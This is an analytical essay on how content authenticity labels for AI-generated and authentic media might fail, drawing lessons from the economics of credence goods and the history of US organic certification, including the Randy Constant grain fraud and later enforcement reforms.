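# Failure modes of content authenticity labels, judged by the history of product certification

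## How labels work when buyers cannot check for themselves

Content authenticity labels are marks, notices or attached data that give the origin of an image, a video, a recording or a text. Some record which camera took a picture and what editing followed. Others identify an item as produced by generative AI, or as made by a person without it. The European Union's AI Act requires clear labels on deepfakes from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

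Like content authenticity labels, organic seals, energy ratings and website trust marks inform people about something they cannot see in the item itself. These older schemes have decades of history, including frauds, reforms and long disputes over the rules, while content labels have had only a few years. Whether that history is a guide to content labels depends on what the two have in common, starting with the kind of quality being labeled.

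### Qualities that stay hidden

Economists sort the qualities of goods by when a buyer can judge them. The experimental paper *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives the examples of clothes, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and wine, which a buyer judges by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which are expensive to judge even after purchase. Repairs were their typical case. A driver whose car runs again knows that the fault is gone, but cannot tell whether fixing it required the new engine on the bill or only a small adjustment.

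*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a review of this literature, gives some evidence that sellers use the advantage. It cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Customers of these expert services do not know what they need. Labels mostly deal with a simpler kind of ignorance, in which buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether they have received it. Someone who buys organic carrots, for example, cannot tell from eating them how the farmer treated the field.

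It is especially hard for buyers to check how something was made. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) separates attributes that outsiders can detect by gathering many observations from "Potemkin attributes", which only insiders can know, and puts the production process in the second group. The broader term, credence quality, covers both groups and fits pictures well, because a viewer may look at a photograph for an hour without learning whether a camera or a model produced it.

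*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that hidden quality can close a market in which everybody would gain by trading. Suppose that the quality of used cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and that a car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. Every car ought to be sold. Buyers, however, see only the price and know only the average quality of the cars on offer. At a price p, owners offer the cars that are worth less than p to them, so the average quality on offer is p/2, and the average car is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer. Nobody will therefore pay p. Cutting the price does not help, because owners then withdraw the best of the remaining cars, and the average car is again worth only three quarters of the price to a buyer.

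In this model, owners of good cars lose sales because bad cars exist and look identical. Akerlof therefore counted both what cheated buyers lose and the honest business that never takes place as costs of dishonesty. Where buyers judge by an average, sellers also have little incentive to offer good quality, because most of the reward goes to the whole group rather than to the seller who made the effort.

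Photographs in a news feed have no such price, so the model does not fully apply to them, but its reasoning about averages does. A reader who knows that some pictures are fabricated, but cannot tell which, has reason to trust every picture somewhat less, and photographers who take real pictures lose some of that trust.

Akerlof listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and the licensing of trades. A brand works because a disappointed customer can stop buying, but with a credence quality the customer may never find out that the product fell short. Somebody else has to inspect the farm, the factory or the editing desk on the buyer's behalf. Akerlof warned that the private bodies that grow up to do such work tend towards concentrations of power, "with ill consequences of their own".

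### From the standard to the reader

A mark on a package is the result of several steps, but the buyer sees only the mark. A standard-setter decides what the label requires, and a producer applies for it. An auditor then gathers evidence, which may mean walking through the fields or looking at paperwork. A certifier uses that evidence to decide whether the producer or the item meets the standard and, if so, permits the use of the mark.

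One body can fill several of these roles. Cihon and colleagues note that the certifier may assess applicants itself or leave that to a separate body, and that in self-certification the applicant is also the certifier, which creates a conflict of interest. They distinguish two ways a scheme can fail. In the first, an item carries the mark without meeting the criteria, or meets the criteria and is refused the mark. In the second, everyone follows the criteria, but the criteria don't serve the scheme's purpose. Better auditing can fix only the first problem. A rule requiring a notice on every picture edited with AI would have the second problem, because it would cover a family photograph from which someone had removed a stranger but not an unedited photograph with a deceptive caption.

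For the audit, they draw on management research to recommend that assessors return repeatedly, be independent, and collect their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. Failing should have consequences for the applicant. The assessment should also not be onerous, or producers who would pass may not apply. This last recommendation conflicts with the first, because repeated independent inspections are onerous.

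Certification can still work. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which found that certified firms were more likely to have real environmental practices, and that firms with those practices performed better. These are correlations, and better-run firms may be more likely to apply, but they are some evidence that such marks can reflect what firms actually do.

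*Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), an article on the accountability of automated decisions, points out that seals must earn money to survive and that this money comes from their members' fees. The article treats this as a privatisation of scrutiny. Readers, whom certification is meant to benefit, are usually the only party involved that pays the certifier nothing.

### Positive labels, negative labels and missing ones

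Positive labels, such as "organic", "human-made" and a camera's digital signature, mark items that have a quality people want. Negative labels, such as "high in sugar", "disputed" and "AI-generated", mark items that people may want to discount. Producers seek out positive labels but would mostly rather avoid negative ones, so a law has to compel negative labels or an outsider has to attach them. *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that when creators are asked to declare their own use of AI, the people whose use is most harmful are the least likely to comply.

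A missing positive label means something different from a missing warning. An item may lack a positive label because its maker lacks the certified quality, because the maker has it but never applied, or because the label was lost before the item reached the buyer. An item may lack a warning because somebody checked it and found nothing wrong, or because nobody checked. How much a missing label tells buyers depends largely on coverage, the share of items that should carry the label and do. The absence of a seal is a bad sign when nearly every honest producer has one, but it means very little when only one in twenty does.

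How much a reader should infer is a matter of arithmetic. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, a study of website seals, derives the rule from Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(honest | label) = P(label | honest) × P(honest) ÷ [P(label | honest) × P(honest) + P(label | dishonest) × P(dishonest)]

The expression in square brackets is the share of all items that carry the label. For the label to raise trust, the left side must exceed P(honest), the reader's belief beforehand, and that happens only if honest items carry the label more often than items in general do. Since the general rate is an average over the honest and the dishonest, the condition reduces to this:

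P(label | honest) > P(label | dishonest)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images posted as news photographs, 800 are honest, meaning they show what the poster says they show, and 200 are deceptive. A reader who knows only this should give any one image an 80 per cent chance of being honest. The table shows what happens under three labels, each used alone.

| Label | Honest images that carry it | Deceptive images that carry it | Share honest among labelled | Share honest among unlabelled |
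|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badge with careful checks | 240 of 800 | 10 of 200 | 96% | 75% |
| Badge that anyone can buy | 80 of 800 | 60 of 200 | 57% | 84% |
| Warning tag | 16 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 17% | 87% |

The careful badge passes the test because 30 per cent of honest images carry it, compared with 5 per cent of deceptive ones. It therefore multiplies the odds that an image is honest by six, from 4 to 1 up to 24 to 1. The purchased badge fails because deceivers want it more than honest photographers do, a pattern economists call adverse selection. It is a reason to trust an image less, even though most images that carry it are still honest and so it can look respectable to anybody who checks only a handful.

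The last column matters as much as the one before it. The two groups must average out at 80 per cent, so a label that raises trust in the images that carry it has to lower trust in the rest. With the careful badge, 560 honest images end up in the discounted group, more than twice as many as the badge helped. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that sets the standard for signed records of a file's origin, writes that it does not intend a "two-tier media ecosystem" in which people universally trust material without such records less. Its answer to whether people should distrust that material begins with "Maybe". By this arithmetic, some difference between the tiers is unavoidable if the records are informative at all, and the size of the difference depends on coverage.

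The warning tag has the opposite effect, justifying a modest rise in trust for untagged images, from 80 to 87 per cent, though 120 of those 904 images are still deceptive. If the taggers had found only ten deceptive images and tagged no honest ones, trust in the rest should have risen only to 81 per cent.

Readers rarely know any of these rates. Edelman offers two explanations for why worthless seals persist. Some readers are slow to learn that a seal is worthless, so its later holders benefit from the good reputation of the first ones. Others never learn, and if there are enough of them, a worthless seal still earns back its cost.

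### Four ways to fail

Label capture occurs when those who profit from carrying a label control its rules or enforcement. This can happen without a conspiracy. For example, the website certifiers that Edelman studied charged fees to the sites they certified. They had little short-term reason to raise standards, because stricter rules would have discouraged sites from applying or renewing.

False assurance occurs when people trust a labelled item more than the checks behind the label justify. For example, a reader may believe a photograph's caption because the photograph has a "verified" badge, when the check covered only the file. The damage can spread to better labels, because readers who cannot tell producers apart often cannot tell certifiers apart either. The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains*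 (2023), warns that a race to the bottom among certifiers leads to unfounded certificates, which then undermine trust in the sound ones too.

Exclusion occurs when honest producers lose trust or sales because they cannot get or afford a positive label. Writing on the trade site Kaptur, photography market analyst Hans Hartman compares signed photographs to certified organic food. He predicts that people would view AI-labelled images with extreme caution, unlabelled images with "serious caution", and signed camera pictures from a trusted source with baseline suspicion. Hartman says unlabelled images were the overwhelming majority at the time. They would include a bystander's authentic footage from an old phone.

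The implied truth effect occurs when warnings on some items make people more likely to believe items without one. For example, someone scrolls past two false stories, sees a "disputed" tag on the first, and assumes the second has been checked. Experiments have found this effect with fact-checkers' tags. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest that AI notices may produce a similar "implied authenticity effect", in which people assume an image without a notice is real. Part of such a rise in belief can be sound reasoning, as the warning tag in the table shows, so only the rise beyond what the label's coverage supports is a failure.

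Fixing one problem with a label can make another worse. Stricter audits reduce false assurance but make the label more expensive, which shuts out small producers. Making the label cheaper to get brings them back, but it also lets in applicants who would have failed the stricter audits.

### What content labels assert

A provenance record is data attached to a file that states its origin and edits. Records that follow the C2PA standard are called Content Credentials. They carry a digital signature that no longer matches if someone alters the record or the image. They can include when and where a device captured the image, which tools changed it, and whether any of those tools used AI. A successful check establishes that the record is intact and belongs to this file, and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. C2PA states explicitly that the check does not establish whether the content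 is true.

A watermark is part of the content itself. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes how invisible watermarks work. An encoder makes changes to the image or sound that are too small for people to notice, and a decoder can recover the signal later even if the file has changed. The signal usually holds some information about origin, or at least a reference number for finding a fuller record. So a watermark typically conveys something narrow, for instance that a certain company's system generated the image. Visible watermarks, such as a logo in the corner, need no decoder, but people can easily remove or forge them.

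A visible AI notice is a line of text or an icon beside or on top of an item. Wittenberg and colleagues distinguish between describing how content was made and reducing the chance that it misleads, two purposes that such notices tend to blur. Digital art made from a text prompt is AI-generated and deceives nobody, while old footage spliced to misrepresent an event may involve no AI at all. A notice about process describes how the content was made, but readers may well take it as a judgment on whether the content misleads. Wittenberg and colleagues cite experiments in which the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

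Human-made marks assert that a person, not a generative system, made the work. They are the hardest of the four kinds to define. *In Transparency We Trust?* (Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh, 2024), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, places content on a scale modelled on food processing, from raw photographs and unaided prose through light corrections and heavy manipulation to fully synthetic material. A text that its author ran through a grammar checker sits near the raw end. Somebody has to decide where on that scale "human-made" stops, as somebody had to decide which substances an organic farmer may use.

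None of the four means that a claim is true. Suppose someone photographs a real flood, and ten years later someone else posts the picture as this morning's news. The signature may be valid, no AI notice is required, and a human made the image. Young and colleagues write that trust in the content still depends on how far the reader trusts the signer. In this case, though, the signer did nothing wrong, because the falsehood is in the caption.

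### Why the history of products is evidence, and where it may not carry over

Content labels can be compared to product certification because in both cases outsiders cannot see the process, applicants gain from the mark, and readers or buyers have only the mark to go on. *Certification Systems for Machine Learning* (Matus and Veale, 2021) makes a related argument about AI systems. Proposals for certifying such systems had drawn on networking standards, the technical rules that let devices work together. Companies adopt those rules because their products would not connect otherwise. They face no such pressure over a system's hidden properties, such as how its makers collected the data or how much carbon its training emitted, so the paper draws on sustainability certification, which has long dealt with similar properties.

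The distinction concerns AI systems rather than the pictures they produce, but it is also useful for content labels, which belong partly to each type. A provenance record in the wrong format fails immediately because software cannot read it, while a false statement in the right format causes no such error. We should therefore expect more problems with dishonest entries than with the technical side of these schemes.

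Supply chains have a record similar to the provenance record. UNTP's *Chain of Custody and Mass Balance*, a specification for supply-chain records, defines chain of custody as the documented record of how a material moves and changes from origin to final use. This record is separate from the goods, so a dishonest trader can attach the papers for good grain to bad grain. Content labels start out stronger than food labels on this point, because a signed record contains a mathematical digest of the exact file and won't match if someone moves it to another picture.

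A larger difference is that pictures can be copied. A trader can sell a tonne of organic wheat only once, so an auditor can compare the tonnes that came in with the tonnes that went out. A signed picture can legitimately appear on a million screens, so an auditor has no such quantities to compare. But digital files also help honest users, because software can check the signature on every copy with very little computation, whereas a shopper can't test whether a carrot is organic at the till.

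Files can also lose their labels as they are shared. A screenshot does not keep the attached data, and C2PA acknowledges that people can remove it. The coalition's partial solution is to add a watermark or a stored fingerprint that software can use to find the record again. A missing record is weaker evidence than a missing organic seal, because the record may simply have been lost on the way to the reader, while a missing seal usually reflects something the producer did or failed to do. Some attacks on content labels also have no obvious counterpart in the grocery trade. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. A politician caught on video might gain a good deal from an AI watermark on the recording, whereas few people would profit from passing organic wheat off as ordinary wheat.

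The last difference is volume. A food inspector visits a farm and vouches for everything it grows, on the assumption that the farmer works in much the same way from week to week. People post too many images for anyone to inspect each one, and the same person may post a real photograph and a fabricated one within a minute. A certifier can instead examine the camera or program that signs the images. But Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera cannot provide high-confidence records unless its makers build secure hardware into it, because its owner has physical access to the camera and unlimited time to tamper with it.

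## Organic food: grain fraud and the fight over the standard

American farmers sold food as organic for decades before the word had a national definition. Private groups and some states set their own standards, so the word could cover different practices. In 1990 Congress passed the Organic Foods Production Act, which told the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) to write a single set of rules. The rules did not take effect until October 2002, according to USDA's *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023).

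### How a farm gets the seal

The rules forbid genetically modified seed and nearly all synthetic fertilisers and pesticides. Land must go three years without forbidden substances before its harvest can carry the seal. The department sets the standard but does not normally inspect farms itself. It accredits certifiers, some private companies and some state agencies. The Organic Trade Association, the industry's main lobby group, counts 76 of them. Each farm chooses and pays its own certifier. A critic in MPR News' *Can you trust that organic label on imported food?* (2014) objected that certifiers are paid by the farms they judge and compete for their business.

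Each applicant writes an organic system plan, which Penn State Extension's *Protecting Organic Crop Integrity* describes as a working contract between farmer and certifier. The plan lists what the farm buys and uses for each crop, with receipts, along with its yields, sales and record-keeping methods. An inspector then visits once a year. Shepsi Eaton, who farms in Gouldsboro, Maine, told Modern Farmer in *Can You Trust the Organic Food Label?* (2023) that the visit takes a few hours and includes a walk around every plot. The inspector also asks how much seed the farm bought, how much ground it planted, what it harvested and what it sold.

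After harvest, grain buyers rely on documents, typically a copy of the seller's organic certificate. The certificate shows that the farm passed certification, but not that a particular truckload came from that farm. Certifiers used to rely on a second document, a transaction certificate for each load, but USDA notes that its regulations never required one and that not every certifier issues them.

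The gap grew as supply chains lengthened. USDA illustrates this by tracing organic corn from a farm to a carton of eggs. A truck takes the corn to a grain elevator, where it joins other farmers' corn. A trader buys it, stores it in someone else's warehouse, and sells it through a broker, so the buyer and seller never learn each other's names. The corn then travels by rail and barge to a supplier, who mixes it with imported corn. From there it goes to a feed mill and then to the hens. Under the original rules, the trader, broker, warehouse and carriers could all work without certification, and no inspector had to look at their books.

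### The Constant case

Randy Constant had certified organic fields in Missouri and Nebraska and sold grain through Jericho Solutions, a brokerage he owned in Ossian, Iowa. In December 2018 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. He admitted telling customers that his grain came from those fields and was organic when it was not, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Iowa (*Owner of Northeast Iowa Organic Grain Brokerage Pleads Guilty to Fraudulent Sales*). He had bought some of the grain from other growers, some came from his certified fields but had been sprayed with forbidden substances, and some was a mixture of organic and non-organic grain.

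According to the prosecutors' account of the sentencing, *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison*, Constant sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain between 2010 and 2017, enough to fill about 3,600 rail cars. Over 90 per cent of it was falsely claimed to be organic. The sales came to at least $142 million. In 2016 alone, they equalled about 7 per cent of the organic corn and 8 per cent of the organic soybeans grown in the United States. Most of the grain went to feed chickens and cattle, so livestock farmers who followed every rule sold non-organic meat to shoppers who had paid extra for organic.

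Others took part in Constant's fraud. Three farmers near Overton, Nebraska, sold him grain that was mostly not organic and received more than $10 million from him. John Burton sold him ordinary grain and also worked his fields. Burton often sprayed the fields with chemicals and fertilisers that he knew the rules prohibited, as the same prosecutors report in *Missouri Man Sentenced to Nearly Two Years in Prison for His Role* (2019). In 2015, Steven Whiteside signed a form stating that he owned or farmed certain parcels of land and that nobody had used chemicals there for three years, though he had no connection with the land. Constant co-signed the form as the applicant for certification, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Missouri, in *Chillicothe Man Pleads Guilty to His Role in $142 Million Fraud Scheme*.

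Constant's farms had a certifier throughout the fraud. Quality Assurance International, one of the largest in the industry, approved them for more than a decade. Maryann Kohl, who inspected them for the company in 2007 or 2008, told the Kansas City Star that everything had looked right to her. According to the Star's investigation, which appeared in Salina Post as *Former Kan. ag businessman ran one of the biggest frauds in history* (2020), a dishonest seller can keep a second set of books. Quality Assurance International said that a "highly-organized and sophisticated enterprise" had misled its inspectors. Its parent company, NSF International, said that Constant had gone to great lengths to deceive certifiers but would not specify what he had done.

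Much of the fraud need not have been sophisticated. An inspector walking Constant's certified fields would not have seen the grain that other people were growing in Overton. Spraying leaves signs, but a farmer who knows the inspection date can plan around it.

An early warning came in 2007, when Nevada Soy Products, a maker of organic soybean oil, bought a railcar of soybeans from Jericho Solutions and had them tested. One sample was as much as 20 per cent genetically modified, according to The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Company implicated in organic grain fraud connected to similar incident in 2007*. Jericho denied fault. Nevada Soy lost $100,000, and its certifier, the Nevada Department of Agriculture, complained to USDA, but the company's owner never heard back. Three years later, USDA's inspector general found that the organic programme rarely followed up complaints. The auditors also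 found that none of the four certifiers they examined, which together oversaw about 5,000 farms and businesses, was testing crops for residues.

A competitor exposed the scheme by noticing that Constant was selling too much grain at too low a price. Federal agents searched his house in June 2017. In August 2019 a judge sentenced him to 122 months in prison, and he died by suicide three days later. The Nebraska farmers received 3, 20 and 24 months, and Burton received 22.

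The true total may be larger. The Star traced the fraud back to 2006 or 2007. *The Great Organic Food Fraud*, a letter from the Real Organic Project, a farmers' group critical of the department, cites a New Yorker article that put the fraud at a quarter of a billion dollars between 2001 and 2018. The Organic Trade Association agrees that this was the largest organic fraud in US history but says the article got facts wrong for the sake of a good story.

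Clarence Mock, who defended one of the Nebraska farmers, told the Star that nobody had lost money, since every buyer in the chain resold the goods and no shopper fell ill. But shoppers had paid for something they did not get, and prosecutors said the fraud also hurt organic farmers who had obeyed the law, because Constant's grain diluted their market. Those farmers' losses fit Akerlof's second cost of dishonesty, the honest business that never takes place. Mock's argument also helps explain why the fraud lasted so long, since only the buyer who happened to run a genetic test could tell that there was reason to complain.

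### Why a laboratory seldom settles the question

The organic label describes how a farmer grew a crop, and most of that leaves no lasting mark on the grain. A laboratory can find an inserted gene in a soybean, but it can detect pesticide residues only if someone samples the crop before rain or time removes them. Synthetic nitrogen fertiliser is harder still to detect, because a plant takes up nitrogen in the same simple compounds whether it came from manure or a factory.

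A positive residue test can also mislead, because spray drifts across fences, and elevators and trucks hold traces of earlier loads. US rules therefore let a crop keep its organic status with residues of up to 5 per cent of the federal safety limit, provided the farmer did not apply the substance. A high reading is good evidence that something went wrong, though it may not show who was responsible. Most conventional grain might pass when tested, so a clean reading is weak evidence of honest farming.

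Cheats can also learn which test to expect. The Star concluded that after the railcar incident, Constant never again tried to sell genetically modified grain as organic. He switched to conventional grain that was not genetically modified, which passes the genetic test.

### Counting acres

Quantities are harder to fake than appearances. An acre yields a limited amount of corn, so a farm's certified acreage limits how much it can honestly sell. A farm with 600 certified acres that yield 120 bushels each can grow about 72,000 bushels. If it sells 200,000, it has bought grain from another supplier, and the inspector can ask to see that supplier's certificate.

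A rough version of this sum, using only totals, casts doubt on Constant's business. He sold 11.5 million bushels over eight seasons, or about 1.4 million a year. Even if it had all been corn, at 120 bushels an acre he would have needed about 12,000 acres every year, and more for soybeans, which yield far less. Salina Post reports that he did not have access to nearly enough organic land. Nobody responsible for checking had compared his sales with his acreage.

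Organic inspectors use two forms of this check. A mass-balance audit compares what an operation harvested or bought with what it sold, used or still has in storage. A yield analysis compares the harvest with what the land could have produced. Mass balance suits traders, who grow nothing, but is weaker on its own for farmers. A farmer who secretly buys conventional grain can record it as harvest, and the books will balance. Only the yield analysis then shows that the recorded harvest was too big for the farm.

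Both depend on accurate figures for land, so Whiteside's false form matters beyond the few parcels it named. More certified land raises the amount a farm can plausibly sell, so a cheat who expects an inspector to count acres has a reason to add some on paper.

Such a mismatch can last for years. James Wolf, a certified organic farmer in Minnesota, bought conventional grain and resold it as organic between 2013 and 2021, for a profit of more than $19.6 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Minnesota, in *Cottonwood County Farmer Pleads Guilty in $19 Million Organic Grain Fraud Scheme*. His certificate was genuine, and he gave buyers copies of it. They paid him more than $46 million, according to the indictment figures in DTN Progressive Farmer's *Wolf Sentenced to 3 Years in Prison* (2023). Prosecutors told the Star Tribune that they found out only because the company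 that sold him the conventional grain went through a consolidation (*Minnesota farmer gets prison time for organic grain fraud scheme*). In both Wolf's case and Constant's, the first sign came from someone in the grain trade rather than from an annual inspection.

### Grain that changed on the voyage

While Constant was selling from the Midwest, American organic farmers were mostly worried about imports from Turkey. In one year the United States imported $118 million of organic corn from Turkey, more than twice as much as from all other countries combined, according to Modern Farmer's *Dirty Feed, Done Dirt Cheap* (2018). Spending on Turkish organic soybeans rose 268-fold between 2013 and 2016. In September 2016, John Bobbe, who ran an organic farmers' marketing group, gave the department the names of several suspect ships and one importer. He says officials replied that it was too late to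 investigate.

In May 2017 the Washington Post reported that a ship had carried 36 million pounds of soybeans from Ukraine to California by way of Turkey, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary, *Massive Imports Of Corn And Soybeans Belie "Organic" Label* (2017). The soybeans had been fumigated with a pesticide and were priced as ordinary soybeans at the start of the trip. By the time they arrived, their papers listed them as organic, which added about $4 million to their value. Dealers had already distributed about 21 million pounds, mostly to organic farmers as feed, when investigators tracked the soybeans down. USDA counts three such shipments, of between 36 and 46 million pounds each, all from Black Sea producers who had no organic certificate.

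The USDA Office of Inspector General's September 2017 audit, *National Organic Program*, found that the department could not give reasonable assurance that anyone checked the documents for organic imports at the ports. The programme had only $9.1 million to oversee a market of roughly $47 billion, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *Organic Imports Questioned* (2017).

The best evidence that counting works comes from 2018 and 2019, when the department compared the yields that Black Sea farms reported with what they could be expected to grow, and traced who had handled the grain. At least 180 operations, 60 per cent of those in the region, lost their certification. The region's share of US organic grain and oilseed imports, by value, fell from 49 per cent in 2016 to 21 per cent in 2018.

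USDA's second case is India, where the figures are harder to interpret. After audits found an Indian government agency's controls too weak, the department stopped letting it accredit certifiers and gave farms and firms 18 months to find a certifier accredited by USDA itself. The number of certified operations fell 63 per cent, from 4,023 to 1,471. The department suggests that this may indicate how much fraud and mishandling had gone on. But the value of imports fell by only 39 per cent, so the operations that dropped out seem to have exported less, on average, than those that stayed. Some were probably cheats, but others may have been small honest producers for whom a new certifier was too expensive or too far away. The totals don't show how many there were of each.

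### The enforcement rule

Congress ordered stricter oversight in its farm bill of 2018. The resulting rule, Strengthening Organic Enforcement, appeared in January 2023, and businesses had to comply from 19 March 2024. These are its main changes:

| | Before | Since March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Brokers, traders and importers | Many needed no certification | Most need it |
| Import certificates | Optional for much of the trade | Compulsory for nearly all organic imports |
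| Unannounced inspections | Left to each certifier | At least 5 per cent of a certifier's operations each year |
| Mass-balance audits | No explicit national requirement | Part of every annual inspection |
| Tracing a product's source | Records required, checks varied | Inspectors trace it back to the last certified operation |

The first change closes a gap that an earlier swindler exploited. A man in South Dakota sold $71 million of falsely labelled grain and oilseeds between 2012 and 2018. When the department revoked his businesses' certifications, the people behind them set up new brokerages, which did not need certification, and carried on.

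Import certificates now come from a single government database. The exporter's certifier must confirm that the amount on the certificate is organic, either for one shipment or up to a ceiling for a set period. Customs data then provide a mass balance check at the border, because software can compare the amount that arrived with the ceiling and flag any excess. It can also flag a certificate number that no certifier issued. An exporter can still deceive the certifier about the crop, but it has become harder to use a genuine certificate to import more than the amount it covers.

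Other parts of the rule require less than they seem to. USDA set the minimum for unannounced inspections at 5 per cent of operations a year because most certifiers already did that many. If certifiers chose at random, a farm could expect such a visit about once in twenty years, though they may concentrate on risky farms. Certifiers may also give up to four hours' notice. The rule made mass-balance audits compulsory but only recommended yield analysis, which is the best check for catching farmers who record purchased grain as their own harvest.

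The department estimated that the rule would cost businesses about $19 million a year, nearly half of it falling on businesses abroad, and bring benefits of about $33 million. It received more than 1,500 comments on its proposal, most of them in favour. Farmers and certifiers have since complained about the burden, and the cost of certification is hardest on small farms.

There is still little evidence of results. The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Organic farmers, certifiers express concerns about USDA Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule* (2025) reports that, early in 2025, Jennifer Tucker, who runs the organic programme, said up to 95 per cent of import certificates were valid. She said this had closed the gap on products arriving without one. The figure measures paperwork, since a valid certificate matches an entry in the database. That entry is only as reliable as the certifier's knowledge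 of a farm that may be thousands of miles away.

In June 2026 Representative Zach Nunn of Iowa co-sponsored a bill on imported organic feed, saying that such feed can enter the country on foreign certificates without routine residue testing (Ripon Advance, *Nunn cosponsors bipartisan bill to ensure foreign organic food labels meet U.S. standards*, 2026). Residue tests would catch some careless fraud and fumigated cargo, but they would still miss plenty of conventional grain sold as organic.

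Recent prison sentences don't show whether the rule works either, because the frauds took place before businesses had to comply with it. Wolf's sales ended in 2021. Mark Haines, an Iowa grower, received 33 months for selling grain as organic after planting chemically treated seed and hiding this from the state certifier (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa, *Sigourney Man Sentenced to Mail Fraud and Defrauding the IRS*). He had pleaded guilty in April 2023, eleven months before the compliance date.

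### Who decides what organic means

Constant's grain broke the organic rules. A longer-running dispute is over whether large companies have shaped the definition of organic to suit themselves, so that the food they sell complies with it. That would be label capture, because companies that profit from carrying the seal would be influencing what it means.

The argument began with ingredients. The 1990 law set up the National List, which names the synthetic substances that organic producers may use and the natural ones that they may not. It also created the National Organic Standards Board, whose fifteen members represent farmers, processors, retailers, certifiers, scientists, environmentalists and consumers. The department may add a synthetic substance to the list only if the board recommends it by a two-thirds majority, so processors cannot win a vote alone.

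Arthur Harvey, an organic blueberry grower in Maine, thought the department's rules were still looser than the law, and in 2002 he sued without a lawyer. In January 2005, in *Harvey v. Veneman*, a federal appeals court agreed with him on three points. The law banned synthetic ingredients in processed organic food, but the rules allowed those on the National List. The rules also seemed to let processors use any non-organic farm ingredient they could not buy in organic form, and the court limited this to ingredients on the list. Finally, the rules let dairy herds converting to organic eat one-fifth conventional feed for nine months, although the law required a full year of organic feed.

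Harvey had shown that the rules broke the statute, and before the year ended Congress changed the statute. The Organic Trade Association had lobbied for the amendment, which took up a few lines in an agricultural spending bill. It allowed listed synthetics in processed food again, let converting herds graze and eat crops from a farm's own land in its last year before certification, and gave the department an emergency procedure for naming ingredients in short supply. The change was legally proper, but a shopper who bought a box of organic biscuits in 2004 and another in 2006 saw the same seal on both, with no sign that a court had ruled against the recipe in between.

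The rule for keeping substances on the list changed more quietly. Each substance comes up for review every five years. Until 2013 it dropped off unless two-thirds of the board voted to keep it. The department then changed the rule so that a substance stays unless two-thirds vote to remove it. Removal now takes ten of the board's fifteen votes, where six were once enough. Even then, the department may keep the substance. In 2016 the board recommended removing carrageenan, a thickener made from seaweed, but the department renewed it in 2018, saying the substitutes did not do the same job.

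### Tomatoes without soil, hens without grass

Hydroponic growers raise plants in water or an inert material and feed them dissolved nutrients. The 1990 law requires organic plans to foster soil fertility, and in 2010 the board advised against certifying crops grown without soil. The department never turned that advice into a rule. Some certifiers accepted hydroponic farms while others refused them, so a grower refused by one could apply to another. The Cornucopia Institute, a farm policy watchdog, filed a legal complaint against several agribusinesses and their certifiers. According to the complaint, reported in Food Consumer's *Industry Watchdog* (2016), more than 100 soil-less operations had certification by 2016.

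In November 2017 the board voted eight to seven against banning hydroponic farms from organic certification. The department then confirmed that they could qualify. The Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group, sued together with several soil-based farms, but they lost in a district court in 2021 and on appeal in 2022. The judges accepted the department's reading that the soil requirement applies only to farms that use soil. Hydroponic growers argue that they avoid forbidden pesticides, save water and can supply shops all year. Soil farmers reply that organic farming began with the idea of building soil, and that they now compete on price with greenhouses that don't do that work.

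Organic hens must have access to the outdoors, but some very large egg farms met this requirement with roofed, screened porches. In January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, the department issued a rule that porches would no longer count as outdoor access. The Trump administration delayed the rule and withdrew it in 2018, saying it exceeded the department's legal powers. The Biden administration restored most of it in 2023 and gave existing egg farms until 2029 to provide the outdoor space.

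Industry groups fought on both sides of the stricter animal rule, so capture by industry does not fully explain this episode. The Organic Trade Association, which had lobbied to overturn the Harvey ruling, supported the rule and sued the government for withdrawing it. Many of its members had already spent money on outdoor space and did not want to compete with farms that had not. Large egg producers and conventional livestock groups opposed the rule. Firms that carry a label may want its standard looser or stricter, depending on which costs they have already paid.

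The weak animal rules also made the grain fraud more damaging. The Counter observed in *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history, Iowa grain seller sentenced to 10 years in prison* that, as welfare standards eroded, organic feed had become arguably the main difference between organic and conventional meat. Meat from animals that ate Constant's grain lacked that difference too.

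### A label on top of the label

Farmers who had lost these arguments founded the Real Organic Project in 2018. To use its add-on mark, a farm must first hold USDA certification and then pass a further inspection. The extra standard excludes hydroponic crops and confined livestock. In the same years, other groups launched Regenerative Organic Certified, which adds requirements on soil, animals and workers. An add-on avoids rebuilding the whole inspection system and lets stricter farms set themselves apart without winning a vote in Washington. But it relies on the USDA certification, so it is exposed to any fraud that certification has missed, and shoppers must learn the difference between two marks that both use the word "organic".

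The Real Organic Project regards lax enforcement and a loose standard as the same problem. It believes that large companies have more influence than farmers in the national programme, and that the certificate should state how many acres a farm has. Listing the acreage would cost little and would let any grain buyer check whether a farm could have grown the amount it was selling, a check that nobody made on Constant.

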